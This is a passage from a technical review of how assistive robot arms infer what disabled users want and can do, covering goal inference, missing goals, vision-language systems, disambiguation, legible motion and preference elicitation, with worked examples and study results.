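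Pain is hard to classify as either a constraint or a preference. Stocking and colleagues treat painful positions as constraints, which is sensible if the aim is to find the source of the pain. But a person may accept a painful reach for the phone and not for a napkin, and a constraint can't represent that difference.

Scobee and Sastry's method also requires that the person never breaks a constraint. If a spasm straightens the user's elbow even once, the method discards the elbow limit, however well that limit explains the user's other reaches.

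The robot can reduce the uncertainty about the reward by setting the task itself. In *Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), a robot holds out a mug at various points while cameras measure the user's joint angles. The software predicts those angles for many possible sets of limits and uses Bayes' rule to favour the sets that gave the most accurate predictions. In simulations, it usually needed 20 to 25 handovers, and its average error was less than 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 like Lagomarsino and Tassi's.

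One man then tried it with imitated impairments of the shoulder or elbow. When his elbow could move freely and his shoulder almost freely, the software still put the severity of the elbow's impairment at about 0.4. In the earlier example, that severity would reduce the elbow's range from 0–140 degrees to 30–118. Moving his shoulder had brought his hand so close to the mug that he hardly needed to move his elbow, and the software could not tell whether he couldn't use it or just didn't need to. Semeraro and colleagues suggest choosing each position of the mug for what it would reveal, which should also shorten the test. A shorter test would help people who tire quickly, since fatigue may affect the measurements by the twentieth reach.

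### Rating ability from video

A robot could collect evidence with less effort from the user by watching ordinary activities. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to rate what tasks demand of a person. In the home version, the model rates each task low, medium or high on 15 criteria, such as reaching overhead, grip strength and memory, taken from standard assessments of functional capacity. A simple statistical model then compares the tasks the user does alone with those they ask the robot to do.

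The ratings therefore describe tasks, and the robot learns about the user only indirectly. If someone always asks for help with high shelves, the robot learns that they want help when a task involves reaching up, but not whether they can't reach or would rather not. This distinction hardly matters for offering help, but it matters a great deal if the robot uses the same record to decide what the user could do for themselves. A task the user does alone also counts as one they don't want help with, even if it took them half an hour and hurt.

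Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on three sets of home videos, with ten runs for each. In one set, the user did the low tasks alone and asked for help with the high ones, then said "help me with the laundry". The robot most often suggested moving a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. In 29 of the 30 runs, at least one of its top two suggestions fitted the user's earlier requests and helped to start the washing machine. Generating the suggestions took about a minute. The results show that the suggestions usually matched past requests, but Aliasghari and Nejat did not compare the ratings with a therapist's, and they leave studies with users to future work.

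Rating the person directly is harder. In *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*, Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2025) used videos of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people. They used a vision-language model to score the exercises in the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, a standard test of movement after a stroke. Its scores were not consistently correct for any exercise. In a related test, one of the better models often confused the two sides of the body. When only one hand was moving, it reported movement in the other more than 60% of the time. This is a serious fault in a tool for assessing strokes, which often weaken one side. Newer models may well do better, but a designer should compare their scores with a therapist's before using them to restrict what a robot offers.

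### When ability changes

Fatigue can change a user's ability within minutes, and spasticity, muscle tightness that comes and goes, can change it within a day. Recovery may take months, and a progressive disease may take away movement over years. Liu and colleagues say that their therapists' scores are dependable for stable conditions but that other conditions need frequent reassessment. Semeraro and colleagues point out that repeatedly bringing a clinician back to reassess the user is hard.

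A robot soon has evidence when a user gets weaker, because they fail to reach a cup, but it can miss an improvement if it keeps acting on its old model. Suppose the model assumes Natalia can turn her head only 30 degrees, and she recovers enough to turn it 45. The robot never brings the fork past 30 degrees, so she never turns further to eat, and every meal appears to confirm the old limit. Lagomarsino and Tassi's rule for widening a limit helps only if the user has some reason to move past it.

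One remedy is to make the robot less certain of a limit as time passes. Jain and Argall's method for changing goals moves a little probability to the alternatives at each step, and it would work for limits too. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that a user can't turn past 30 degrees, and assumes a 5% chance each week that this has stopped being true. After ten weeks without new evidence, it is only 57% sure. It could then test the limit by holding the fork at 35 degrees for a moment, and bring it closer if the user doesn't take the food. Some users will find these tests tiresome or painful, so they should be able to turn them off.

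No single rate of discounting old data suits every change in a user's abilities. Aliasghari and Nejat retrain their model on the past seven days of data, partly to keep up with changes in physical condition. That is fast enough for most recoveries, but much too slow for a user who can lift a cup at breakfast and not at dinner. A model that gave little weight to data more than a few hours old would track the fatigue, but the next morning the robot might still not offer the user the cup. The robot would do better to keep two estimates, a slowly changing one of what the user can do when rested and another of how tired or stiff they are now.

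## What if the user's goal is not on the robot's list?

The methods described so far assume that the user's goal is on the robot's list, but in a kitchen it often won't be. Someone may want to pick up the phone in their lap, reach a cup that a caregiver has just put down, or push a plate away instead of picking it up. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so a goal that isn't listed gets none.

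### Certain of the wrong goal

Suppose the list again contains a mug on the left and a bowl on the right, but the user wants the phone in their lap. They pull the joystick back three times. In the robot's model, a user pulls back with probability 0.02 if they want the mug and 0.01 if they want the bowl. Neither goal explains the pulls well, but the robot's estimate depends only on the ratio of these probabilities. Each pull doubles the odds in favor of the mug, so after three pulls they are 8 to 1, and the robot assigns the mug a probability of 89%.

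One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. Suppose it has a prior of 5%, the mug and the bowl share the rest, and a user who wants something else is equally likely to move the joystick in any of six directions:

| Goal | Probability of three pulls back | Belief without "something else" | Belief with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.000008 | 89% | 1.6% |
| Bowl | 0.000001 | 11% | 0.2% |
| Something else | 0.0046 | – | 98.2% |

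A missing goal is a different error from a wrong model of the user's abilities. When a tight muscle kept the user from pushing left, the mug was on the list, so correcting the choice set stopped the robot favouring the bowl. That correction can't help a user who wants the phone, because the robot gives any goal that isn't on its list a probability of 0.

However, the two errors can look identical. If a tight muscle draws the user's arm towards their body, they may pull back three times while wanting the mug. The robot would then calculate a 98% probability that they wanted something else, and would stop helping them reach the mug even though it was on its list.

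Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, measured how well each goal explains the user's input, instead of only comparing the goals with each other. For each goal, their software estimates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{t\,k}{2\,\Delta}$$

where $t$ is the number of time steps, $k$ is the number of components in each movement, and $\Delta$ is how much more the user's path costs than the best path to that goal. The user's share of control is $1/\hat\beta$, up to a maximum of 100%. After ten steps with three components each, an extra cost of 3 gives $\hat\beta=5$, so the robot has 80% of the control. An extra cost of 15 gives $\hat\beta=1$, and the user has all of it.

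In a test run towards an unlisted goal, the ordinary estimate of the probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, while $\hat\beta$ stayed low enough to leave the user in control. Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer a simulated JACO robot arm. When their goal was not on the list, they made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with this method than with blending towards a listed goal. They also demonstrated each new task five times, and the robot learned from these demonstrations to help with it.

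But Jain used a low $\beta$ to describe a person who steers unreliably, whereas Zurek and colleagues use it as a sign that the goal is missing from the robot's list. They acknowledge that a very noisy operator with a familiar goal may seem to be doing something new. In the example, a user whose tremor raises the extra cost from 3 to 15 loses all assistance. That is safer than being pulled towards the wrong object, but it withdraws help from the people who need it most.

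### Finding goals with a camera

A robot can also make its own list. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, describe a system called VOSA (Vision-Only Shared Autonomy), which uses one depth camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view. After removing the table and background, the software sorts the remaining points into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. The robot doesn't need to know what the objects are. It scores each one by

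$$c(g)=0.3\,(u\cdot a_g)+0.7\,e^{-d_g}$$

where $u$ is the user's command, $a_g$ is the direction from the hand to object $g$, and $d_g$ is the distance. The robot blends the user's command with movement towards the object that scores highest, and its own share never exceeds 80%.

Eighteen people from a university campus used a joystick with two control modes to compare VOSA with unassisted control and with the same assistance using a list of goals supplied in advance. When the list was complete, VOSA did almost as well as the assistance that used it, with times within a 10.5% margin, and was significantly faster than unassisted control (p = 0.03).

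In another task, the target stood behind and between two other objects, and the list given to the robot contained only those two. The robot kept switching between them, and one participant said it was "stuck in an infinite loop". Average frustration with this assistance was 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for VOSA and 1.6 for unassisted control. A majority of participants preferred VOSA, 38% preferred unassisted control, and nobody preferred the assistance with the incomplete list.

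This failure happened because the target was so close to the listed objects that at least one of them always scored highly. Bayes' rule was not the cause, since VOSA's scores don't have to add up to one. Leaving the scores unnormalised is therefore not enough to prevent the failure if closeness counts as strong evidence. VOSA's own list is also incomplete. It contains only objects to pick up, and Belsare and colleagues supplied the places to put them down.

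GUIDER, the system described in *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), narrows the list to objects the gripper can hold. It combines a depth image with two neural networks, one that picks out what tends to catch a person's eye and one that separates the objects. Geometric tests then check whether each object fits the gripper. As the user steers, an object's score rises if the gripper is close and approaching, and falls if the gripper is far away or retreating.

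Five people each did five tasks in a simulator, and the researchers ran the recordings through GUIDER and two earlier prediction methods. In one task, participants tried to grasp a coffee can that was too large for the gripper, and were then told to take a piece of fruit instead. GUIDER identified the fruit 23.6 seconds before the final command, compared with 7.8 seconds for Robot Trajectron, which predicts an arm's path. GUIDER may owe part of that lead to having already ranked the can low, even though participants were trying to grasp it at first. It would also rank the can low for a user who wanted to push it aside.

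Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER*, applied the method to recordings from a real arm and replaced whole objects with the regions the gripper could grasp. They call the result a probability distribution over feasible grasps, though in the original equations each candidate has its own score and the scores need not add up to one. One operator used a joystick to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings, in 20 steps. The correct target was among the candidates every time. On average, GUIDER identified it after 3.7 seconds, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it, and kept it as its prediction for 96.4% of the remaining time. That share fell to 67.4% when the target was one of three similar tea bags.

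Building the list took another 4.9 seconds on average. The list then stayed fixed for the rest of the step, so it would not include a cup that someone put down later. The study had no comparison method, and GUIDER never helped the operator, so it isn't known whether these early predictions would make anyone faster.

### Goals proposed by a language model

Cameras can find objects, but the same object can serve several purposes. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to list combinations of an object and one of eight skills, such as picking up, pouring or pressing a button. In a second call, the model receives a series of camera images, with the gripper marked and an arrow showing its movement, and chooses from the list. The software makes this second call several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The user presses a key to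 accept or refuse. If they accept, the robot carries out the skill. Otherwise, they continue steering.

Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper to control a mobile robot with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can move and turn in every direction. They fetched and poured pasta, moved toys between rooms and opened doors:

| Method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| Unassisted control | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
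| Recursive Bayesian inference from distance | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| Nearest goal | 40.3% | 248.0 s |

The two older methods even had some help from Casper, which chose the skill and left them to choose the object.

The agreement check reduced false predictions, mainly by making the robot wait while the user's movement was still ambiguous. It helps less when the user's goal isn't on the list. The second call's instructions limit it to listed goals, so every answer can be the same wrong one. The user's refusal would stop the robot but wouldn't identify what they wanted.

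*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) also uses a vision-language model, but with a fixed list of five instructions whose probabilities add up to one, so it again leaves no room for a goal that isn't on the list. The study also shows that knowing the goal isn't enough if the robot is bad at the task. Twelve people succeeded in 83% of attempts without help, but in 44% when the robot's control depended on its confidence in their goal. Half the attempts took place in conditions unlike the robot's training. Success rose to 92% when the software also checked whether several movements generated by the robot agreed with each other.

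Another system works without a list. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe, in free-form text, what the operator is doing and the wider aim, such as picking up an apple to put it on a plate. Its descriptions of the aim scored 0.821 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.554 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose model. When neither the action nor the aim had appeared in training, the score was 0.717. The model can describe some goals that nobody listed, though a high score doesn't guarantee that a description names the right object.

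In five tasks on a real robot arm, operators wearing a motion-tracking glove approved the first model's description of the goal, and a second model finished the task. They spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o supplied the description, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. But the second model had trained on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, so it might be unable to carry out an unfamiliar goal even if the first model described it perfectly.

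### Saying it aloud

The user could name the goal. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), software transcribes a spoken command and passes it to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. The model moves the arm towards the object by itself. When the wrist camera shows that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper, the system gives control to the user. The user then uses a joystick to line up the gripper while the model continues to influence the movement. Afterwards, the model takes over again.

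Seventeen able-bodied novices had seven minutes to open a drawer and put four objects in their places. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks with Assistron, 96.3% with the joystick alone, and 13.7% when the model had only their spoken commands. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (325 seconds against 306), but people spoke or steered for only about 183 of those seconds (56.5%). They reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron, but gave it lower ratings for trust and for whether the robot did what they wanted.

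A robot that accepts open-ended commands still can't pursue every goal. After one user had opened the drawer and asked the robot to put a grape in it, the model kept the robot at the drawer until the user steered it away. Song and colleagues also assume that the user's corrections resemble movements the model might have produced. The model's training therefore acts as a hidden list of goals, and the robot may resist a correction towards a goal that isn't on it.

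Spoken commands exclude people who can't speak and people whose speech the software can't transcribe reliably. These include some ventilator users and some people who have cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease or have had a stroke. A sip-and-puff user can't speak clearly while breathing into the tube. Belsare and colleagues note that language is not a workable interface for many disabled users.

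*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a voice system for a wheelchair-mounted arm that asks for clarification if a request is ambiguous and refuses if the robot hasn't been trained to do it. These responses help keep the robot from replacing an unlisted goal with a listed one. The system handled 55 of 60 test phrases correctly, but the first author spoke all of them. The word "stop" halted the arm in all 20 tests, typically within about a fifth of a second. A user whose speech the software can't recognise would need another way to stop the arm.

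### What most people want and what this user wants

Common sense is a large part of what language models add. Casper can infer that a user carrying a jar of pasta wants to pour it into a cooking pot, even if a laptop is closer. In one recorded example, the older methods chose a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved towards it. A good guess based on what people usually do can save a disabled user many inputs.

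The robot's initial expectation can also outweigh the inputs of someone who wants something unusual. Suppose the robot is holding a bottle of water, and 95% of people would pour it into a glass. This user wants the bottle in a holder on their wheelchair, where they can drink through a straw. The robot starts at odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the glass. The user makes three pushes towards the holder, each twice as likely from someone who wants the holder as from someone who wants the glass. These reduce the odds to 19 to 8, so the robot still gives the glass a probability of about 70%.

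A robot that learns from this user could correct the prior. Suppose it treats the general pattern as 20 past occasions, 19 with the glass and one with the holder. If the user then chooses the holder ten times, the starting odds become 19 to 11 in favor of the glass, and the same three pushes now raise the probability of the holder to 82%. A robot that starts each day with the general prior would make the same mistake every time.

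Jia and colleagues' results suggest how strongly the scene alone can influence a guess. Their model's description of the aim scored 0.776 before an action had begun, when it had only the first images and a record of completed actions, and 0.849 near the end of the action. The training labels also follow common sense, so picking up an apple beside an empty basket counts as the start of putting it in the basket. A user who wanted to eat the apple would have to go against that pattern.

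Casper's prompt instructs the model to remove tasks the robot has already done and not to pick up the same object again, so someone who puts a cup down between sips may find that the robot no longer offers to pick it up. GUIDER favours objects near the centre of the camera's view, and if an object's score starts below 0.05, it can never rise above 0.30, however directly the user steers towards the object. VOSA doesn't use information about what people usually do with objects, but it favours nearby ones, which can have a similar effect.

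### Whose movements do these systems expect?

A better list doesn't correct the robot's model of the user. None of these systems measures what a particular user can do, and each could misread the signals of someone with a motor impairment:

| System | Evidence of what the user wants | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| VOSA | Direction of the command and distance to each object | If the user rests, only distance counts, which favours the nearest object |
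| GUIDER | Whether the hand is close and approaching | A detour caused by the interface lowers the wanted object's score |
| Casper | Images and an arrow showing the hand's movement | With a sip-and-puff, the arrow may show one leg of a staircase |
| Jia and colleagues' model | Four images from the movement so far | The images may show the hand heading for an object the user is only passing |
| Assistron | A spoken command, then the joystick near contact | A muscle may pull the joystick steadily to one side |

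Assistron comes closest to modelling imperfect input. It treats the joystick command as the intended movement plus random error, so the designer can give less weight to commands from an unreliable hand. But the error in this model has no preferred direction. In the simplest case, the resulting movement is a weighted average of the user's command and the model's proposal. Suppose the user wants to go straight ahead and the model proposes the same, but a tight muscle adds 2 cm a second to the left. Equal weights would still leave 1 cm a second of drift. Giving the user's command less weight would reduce the drift, but would also reduce the user's control.

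The division of labour may also suit able-bodied people better than people with motor impairments. Assistron does the long reach and leaves the user to line up the gripper, which requires the finest movements. The novices who were slowest with the joystick alone saved the most time with Assistron, which is encouraging, but they were slow because they lacked practice. Someone with a tremor may find the last few centimetres harder than the rest of the reach.

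No study of these newer systems reports a participant with a motor impairment. Liu and colleagues call tests with such participants a necessary next step for Casper, and a study of VoiceGuard with wheelchair users is under ethics review. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes an older robot that used computer vision to interpret its surroundings and inferred the user's goal from noisy commands. Two people with motor impairments controlled it through electrodes implanted in the brain, and completed tasks that they had failed under direct control.

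## Can asking the user, or showing the robot's guess, settle what is wanted?

A robot that is unsure what a user wants can create a situation in which the user's next input will be more informative, or show its current guess so that the user can correct it early. If the uncertainty is about a lasting preference, the robot can ask. All three methods require some effort from the user, and most are less conclusive for someone who finds it hard to respond.

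### Making the next input count

Suppose a mug is ahead of the robot's hand and to the left, and a bowl is equally far ahead and to the right. A sip-and-puff user who starts in the forward–back mode will puff to go forward whichever object they want, so the robot learns nothing about the goal. In the left–right mode, their next sip or puff would make the robot almost certain which object they want. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) uses a similar example, in which sideways movement distinguishes two goals and movement along the other axis does not.

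In active disambiguation, the robot changes the mode or moves the hand so that the user's next input will distinguish the goals as well as possible. To choose the best place, Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, calculate how much the robot can expect to learn about the goal from the next measured command. This quantity is the mutual information between the two:

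$$I(s)=\sum_g b(g)\sum_m P(m\mid g,s)\,\log_2\frac{P(m\mid g,s)}{P(m\mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the position of the hand together with the control mode, $b(g)$ is the robot's belief in goal $g$, $m$ is the measured command, and $P(m\mid s)$ is the probability of that command averaged over the goals. With even odds and some invented probabilities, the two modes compare like this:

| Mode | Chance of a puff if the user wants the mug | Chance of a puff if the user wants the bowl | Expected information |
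|---|---|---|---|
| Forward–back | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Left–right (a puff moves left) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |

Knowing the goal for certain would provide 1 bit of information. A single puff in the left–right mode raises the probability that the mug is the goal from 50% to 90%.

The probabilities in the formula account for how each person's breaths tend to be misread, as measured in the distortion test described earlier. If one in five of this user's breaths registers as the opposite one, the left–right mode yields only 0.17 bits. If their soft sips always register as soft puffs, it yields nothing, and the robot should look for a better place, perhaps one where a user who wants the mug would move and a user who wants the bowl would change mode. In one of Gopinath's simulated grids, with three goals, the best places in the vertical mode are directly in line with one of the goals. Moving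 up then indicates one goal, moving down another, and leaving the vertical mode the third.

The software also needs a model of how people pursue each goal. Gopinath and colleagues assume that users take short paths with few mode switches, apart from occasional random choices. This assumption matters more than usual here, because the robot chooses places where it will treat one breath as strong evidence. A user who habitually lines the hand up in a fixed order could mislead it badly.

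### Nine people taking turns with a robot

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method with nine people. As in the study of blocking and correction, participants used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated point, but this time towards one of three or four goals. Person and robot took turns, and the robot's turn began when the person had sent no command for about two seconds. If the robot was unsure of the goal, it moved to the most informative place nearby, favouring places close to the likely goals. Otherwise, it moved towards its best guess, as it always did in the comparison condition.

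Over 432 trials, disambiguation significantly reduced the number of mode switches and turns, the total time, and the share of that time people spent steering. Success rates were similar, at 93% and 90%. The robot also gave stronger help towards the right goal, but this doesn't mean it had become certain, because with three goals its share of the control reached its 80% maximum as soon as one goal had a probability of 40%.

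People rated the disambiguating robot higher for working out their goal quickly, but the other robot higher for helping them move towards it. A robot that moves sideways to learn the user's goal may look as though it is going the wrong way, even if it saves time overall. Reported workload hardly differed.

In an earlier experiment in Gopinath's dissertation, the robot changed only the mode, and only when the user pressed a button to request it. Eight people used a robot arm to reach for objects and to pour. With a head array, the requests significantly reduced the total number of button presses. With a joystick, the total stayed about the same. Tasks took about as long with or without the requests, but 12 of 160 attempts failed when requests were available, compared with 2 of 96 when they weren't. Participants sometimes requested a mode and then switched out of it without steering, so the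 robot learned nothing from it. Gopinath suggests that they didn't understand how their next command would help the robot.

### Motion that shows the guess

The robot can also show the user its guess through how it moves. A tissue and a cup might be in almost the same direction from the robot's hand. If the robot moves straight towards the tissue, the user can't tell whether it has guessed right, so they keep steering in case it hasn't. Legible motion exaggerates the difference between the two paths, for example by swinging out to the side of the tissue away from the cup.

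In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu and colleagues score each possible robot movement $a$ by

$$L(a)=\log P(a\mid g^*)-\log\max_{g\neq g^*}P(a\mid g)$$

where $g^*$ is the robot's best guess and $P(a\mid g)$ is the probability that a user with goal $g$ would make that movement. If the straight movement has probability 0.30 for the tissue and 0.28 for the cup, $L$ is 0.07. A curved one with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.12 scores 0.69, although it is a less efficient way to reach the tissue. The robot picks the movement with the best total of $\lambda L$ and closeness to the goal, so a larger $\lambda$ makes it exaggerate more.

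Twenty people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets on a screen. Halfway through each trial, the software paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred:

| | No legibility (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the robot's guess correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
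| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Without legible motion, meaning movement designed to show the robot's guess about what the user wants, people identified that guess barely more often than a coin toss would. Moderately legible motion gave most of the benefit, and some participants found the most legible setting too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their average joystick input by 27% and raised the intuitiveness rating from 5.1 to 8.3. Each reach took about a second longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), which seems worth it for less steering.

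These experiments show that people can recognise a correct guess and relax, but provide much less evidence that they can catch a wrong one. At the highest setting on the screen, participants nearly always thought the robot had understood them and nearly always named its guess correctly, so the guess must nearly always have been right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly evaluate confident mistakes, and that legible motion could make these harder to override. When the robot makes such a mistake, it moves assertively towards the wrong object and the user's command has as little as 20% of the weight, so someone with a weak hand might notice the mistake at once but be unable to correct it.

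### Displaying the guess without changing the robot

Legible motion changes both how the robot moves and what the user knows, so the two effects are hard to separate. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's inference and control the same and changed only what it displayed. They added four displays to VOSA, their earlier system, which finds possible goals with a wrist camera. A tablet showed either a box around the inferred object or boxes around all the candidates, each with a confidence score. A voice through headphones either named the inferred object whenever it changed or read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%.

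Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a more cluttered table. With any of the four displays, the robot's inferred goal matched the real one significantly more of the time than with VOSA alone, and the inferred goal changed significantly less often. The four displays did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so showing the full list of probabilities had no measurable benefit over showing only the best guess.

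Since the inference was identical in every condition, the improvement must have come from the users. When they could see a wrong guess, they presumably steered to correct it, so the display helps only people who can steer differently. Belsare and colleagues call the changes in the robot's guess "corrective inputs", but they didn't count the corrections people made with the joystick. A user might produce fewer changes in the guess and still work harder for each one.

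Participants chose their favourite condition after each task:

| Condition | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, best guess only | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Voice, best guess only | 12% | 16% |
| Voice, likely candidates | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance with no display | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

People liked the extra detail when there was little on the table and ignored it when there was a lot. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task. The preference for a screen may not hold for every wheelchair user. Someone who can't easily turn their head between a tablet and the robot might prefer the voice, as a few participants did for a similar reason.

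### Pairs, rankings and free speech

A preference about speed or distance may last for months, so it can be worth asking the user a few questions about it. The simplest method, as in the coffee example, is to show two movements and ask which is better, but each answer provides at most 1 bit of information.

A ranking of three movements has six possible orders and can provide up to 2.6 bits. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, treat it as a series of Boltzmann choices, in which the user picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. If the movements have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1, the user gives the correct order with probability

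$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e+1}\times\frac{e}{e+1}=0.665\times0.731=0.49$$

The robot can choose its questions with much the same measure as in active disambiguation, looking for options that the user would find easy to rank but whose order it can't predict. Dennler and colleagues point out that this can feel pointless to the user. Once the robot has nearly learned what someone likes, the options whose order it still can't predict tend to be equally mediocre, so the user sees no improvement. Their method draws candidates from around the robot's current estimate of a good movement, sorts them into groups, and shows one from the middle of each group, so the options get better over time but still differ enough to rank.

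Fourteen university students used three methods to teach a JACO arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and to teach a small tabletop robot to make gestures. They preferred the new method to both the purely informative questions and an existing method that improves the options without keeping them distinct. In simulation, the purely informative questions recovered the true preferences slightly more accurately when there were four features, but the new method was more accurate with 16 or 32.

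Ranking also takes time and effort. Each handover lasted nine seconds, so watching three took almost half a minute, and participants ranked them by dragging boxes on a screen. Dennler and colleagues leave tests with sip-and-puff devices, and with people who have motor impairments, to future research.

Users can say what they want in their own words instead of answering set questions. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) compared this approach with a questionnaire and with pairwise choices in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*. The participants were ten adults whose partial or complete paralysis limited their use of their arms. They watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal and gave their preferences for its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing.

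| | Questionnaire | Pairwise choices | Free speech or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | Chose between two configurations, up to 153 times | Commented on each phase of the task |
| Average time | 4 min 10 s | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 choices | 6 min 16 s |

At that pace, all 153 choices would have taken nearly two hours. On the NASA-TLX, a standard measure of workload, free speech had better average scores than pairwise choices on every scale. It also scored lower than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand. It scored slightly higher than the questionnaire on effort and frustration, but only because of one participant who had just come from the pairwise task and was exhausted.

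The pairwise method was a demanding version because it aimed to compare all 153 pairs of the 18 options, in case people's preferences were inconsistent. A knockout would find a consistent person's favourite in 17 choices, or about 12 minutes. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen questions are too demanding for people who tire easily, though they didn't test such questions. The questionnaire was quicker than free speech and not much more tiring, so the main argument for free speech is that it doesn't require a new questionnaire for every task.

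### From a remark to a rule

The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words. A language model sorted each one into categories that occupational therapists use, such as the person's physical abilities, beliefs and surroundings. It then wrote a default for each setting, with exceptions and reasons. One rule sets a medium distance by default and a larger one when the robot approaches from the user's side, because the user was uncomfortable having it there. The model then turned the rules into decision trees of yes-or-no questions, which a robot can follow exactly.

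Shankar and colleagues ran the process ten times for each person. A second language model scored the resulting sets of rules for faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere, and the software kept the best set. If every set had a fault, the software was designed to stop and request human review. When the researchers deliberately damaged 360 sets of rules, the second model scored them with 97% accuracy. However, it checked only their structure, and rules with no structural faults can still make the robot come too close.

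Human reviewers therefore checked the content. Two experts found that the decision trees preserved all 42 rules. Three occupational therapists judged that the resulting behaviour matched what people had said and posed no physical or practical risk. Their ratings were within a point of each other on a five-point scale in 90% of cases. The participants mostly agreed that the settings suited them, but no robot has yet carried out these rules. The study also included only people who could speak or type, so it doesn't address users whose speech the software can't transcribe.

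### When the user does nothing

Once a robot has shown its guess, it is tempting to treat silence as agreement. As mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues' robot does so when the user lets go of the joystick, however unsure it is of the goal. But silence is good evidence only if the user would have objected to a wrong guess. Suppose the robot gives the mug a probability of 70% and moves clearly towards it. The user never interferes with a correct guess, and on this occasion does nothing:

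| Chance that this user corrects a wrong guess | Probability of the mug after silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 0% | 70% |

If a rested user with a good joystick doesn't object to the robot's guess, the guess is almost certainly right. The lack of an objection is almost no evidence when the user is tired, in spasm or waiting to get their breath back. A robot that assumes the 90% figure for everyone will therefore be most overconfident with the people who find it hardest to object.

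Pauses have a different effect in other systems. In Gopinath and colleagues' study, a pause started the robot's turn. People could rest for as long as they liked at the start of their own turn, but if they paused for breath partway through, they lost control and couldn't interrupt the robot until it had finished. Gopinath also describes a method in which the robot gradually returns to treating all possible goals as equally likely while the user sends no input. This avoids counting silence as agreement, but a long enough rest erases what the robot had inferred from the user's earlier inputs.

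The timing of a correction can mislead too. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes earlier findings that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. It also treats when a person intervenes as a sign of how much error they will tolerate. If a user needs three seconds to produce a usable puff, the delay may reflect their breathing rather than their tolerance for error.

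A robot could measure a user's correction rate in a practice session, much as it measures their slips. It would sometimes move towards the wrong object on purpose and count how often the user objected. It would have to repeat the test when the user was tired. For actions that are hard to undo, such as tipping a cup, it would be safer to require a deliberate yes, through whichever signal the user finds easiest.

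### Options nobody offered

A question can include only the options that the robot or its designer has thought of, so it can leave out what the user wants, just as a list of goals can. Under the Boltzmann model, the robot can't detect this from the user's choices between two options, because their probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. With $\beta=1$, a user who values two handovers at 10 and 9 chooses the first 73% of the time, and so does a user who strongly dislikes both and values them at −10 and −11. The robot therefore learns the same thing from both users. If it added "neither" as a third answer, with a value of 0, the second user would almost always choose that.

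A display at least lets the user discover that an option is missing. If they want the phone in their lap and the screen keeps highlighting the mug or the bowl, they can tell that steering more carefully won't help, but they still need some way to add the phone as an option.

Users who speak freely can mention anything, but the robot can act only on the settings it has. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a user who feels unsafe when the robot is on their left. The obvious remedy is to approach from the right, but the software could change only speed, distance and announcements, so at best it could keep the robot further away or slow it down. The resulting rule might pass every check without addressing the user's concern. The robot would do better to tell the user which part of the request it can't carry out.

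### What the user thinks the robot can do

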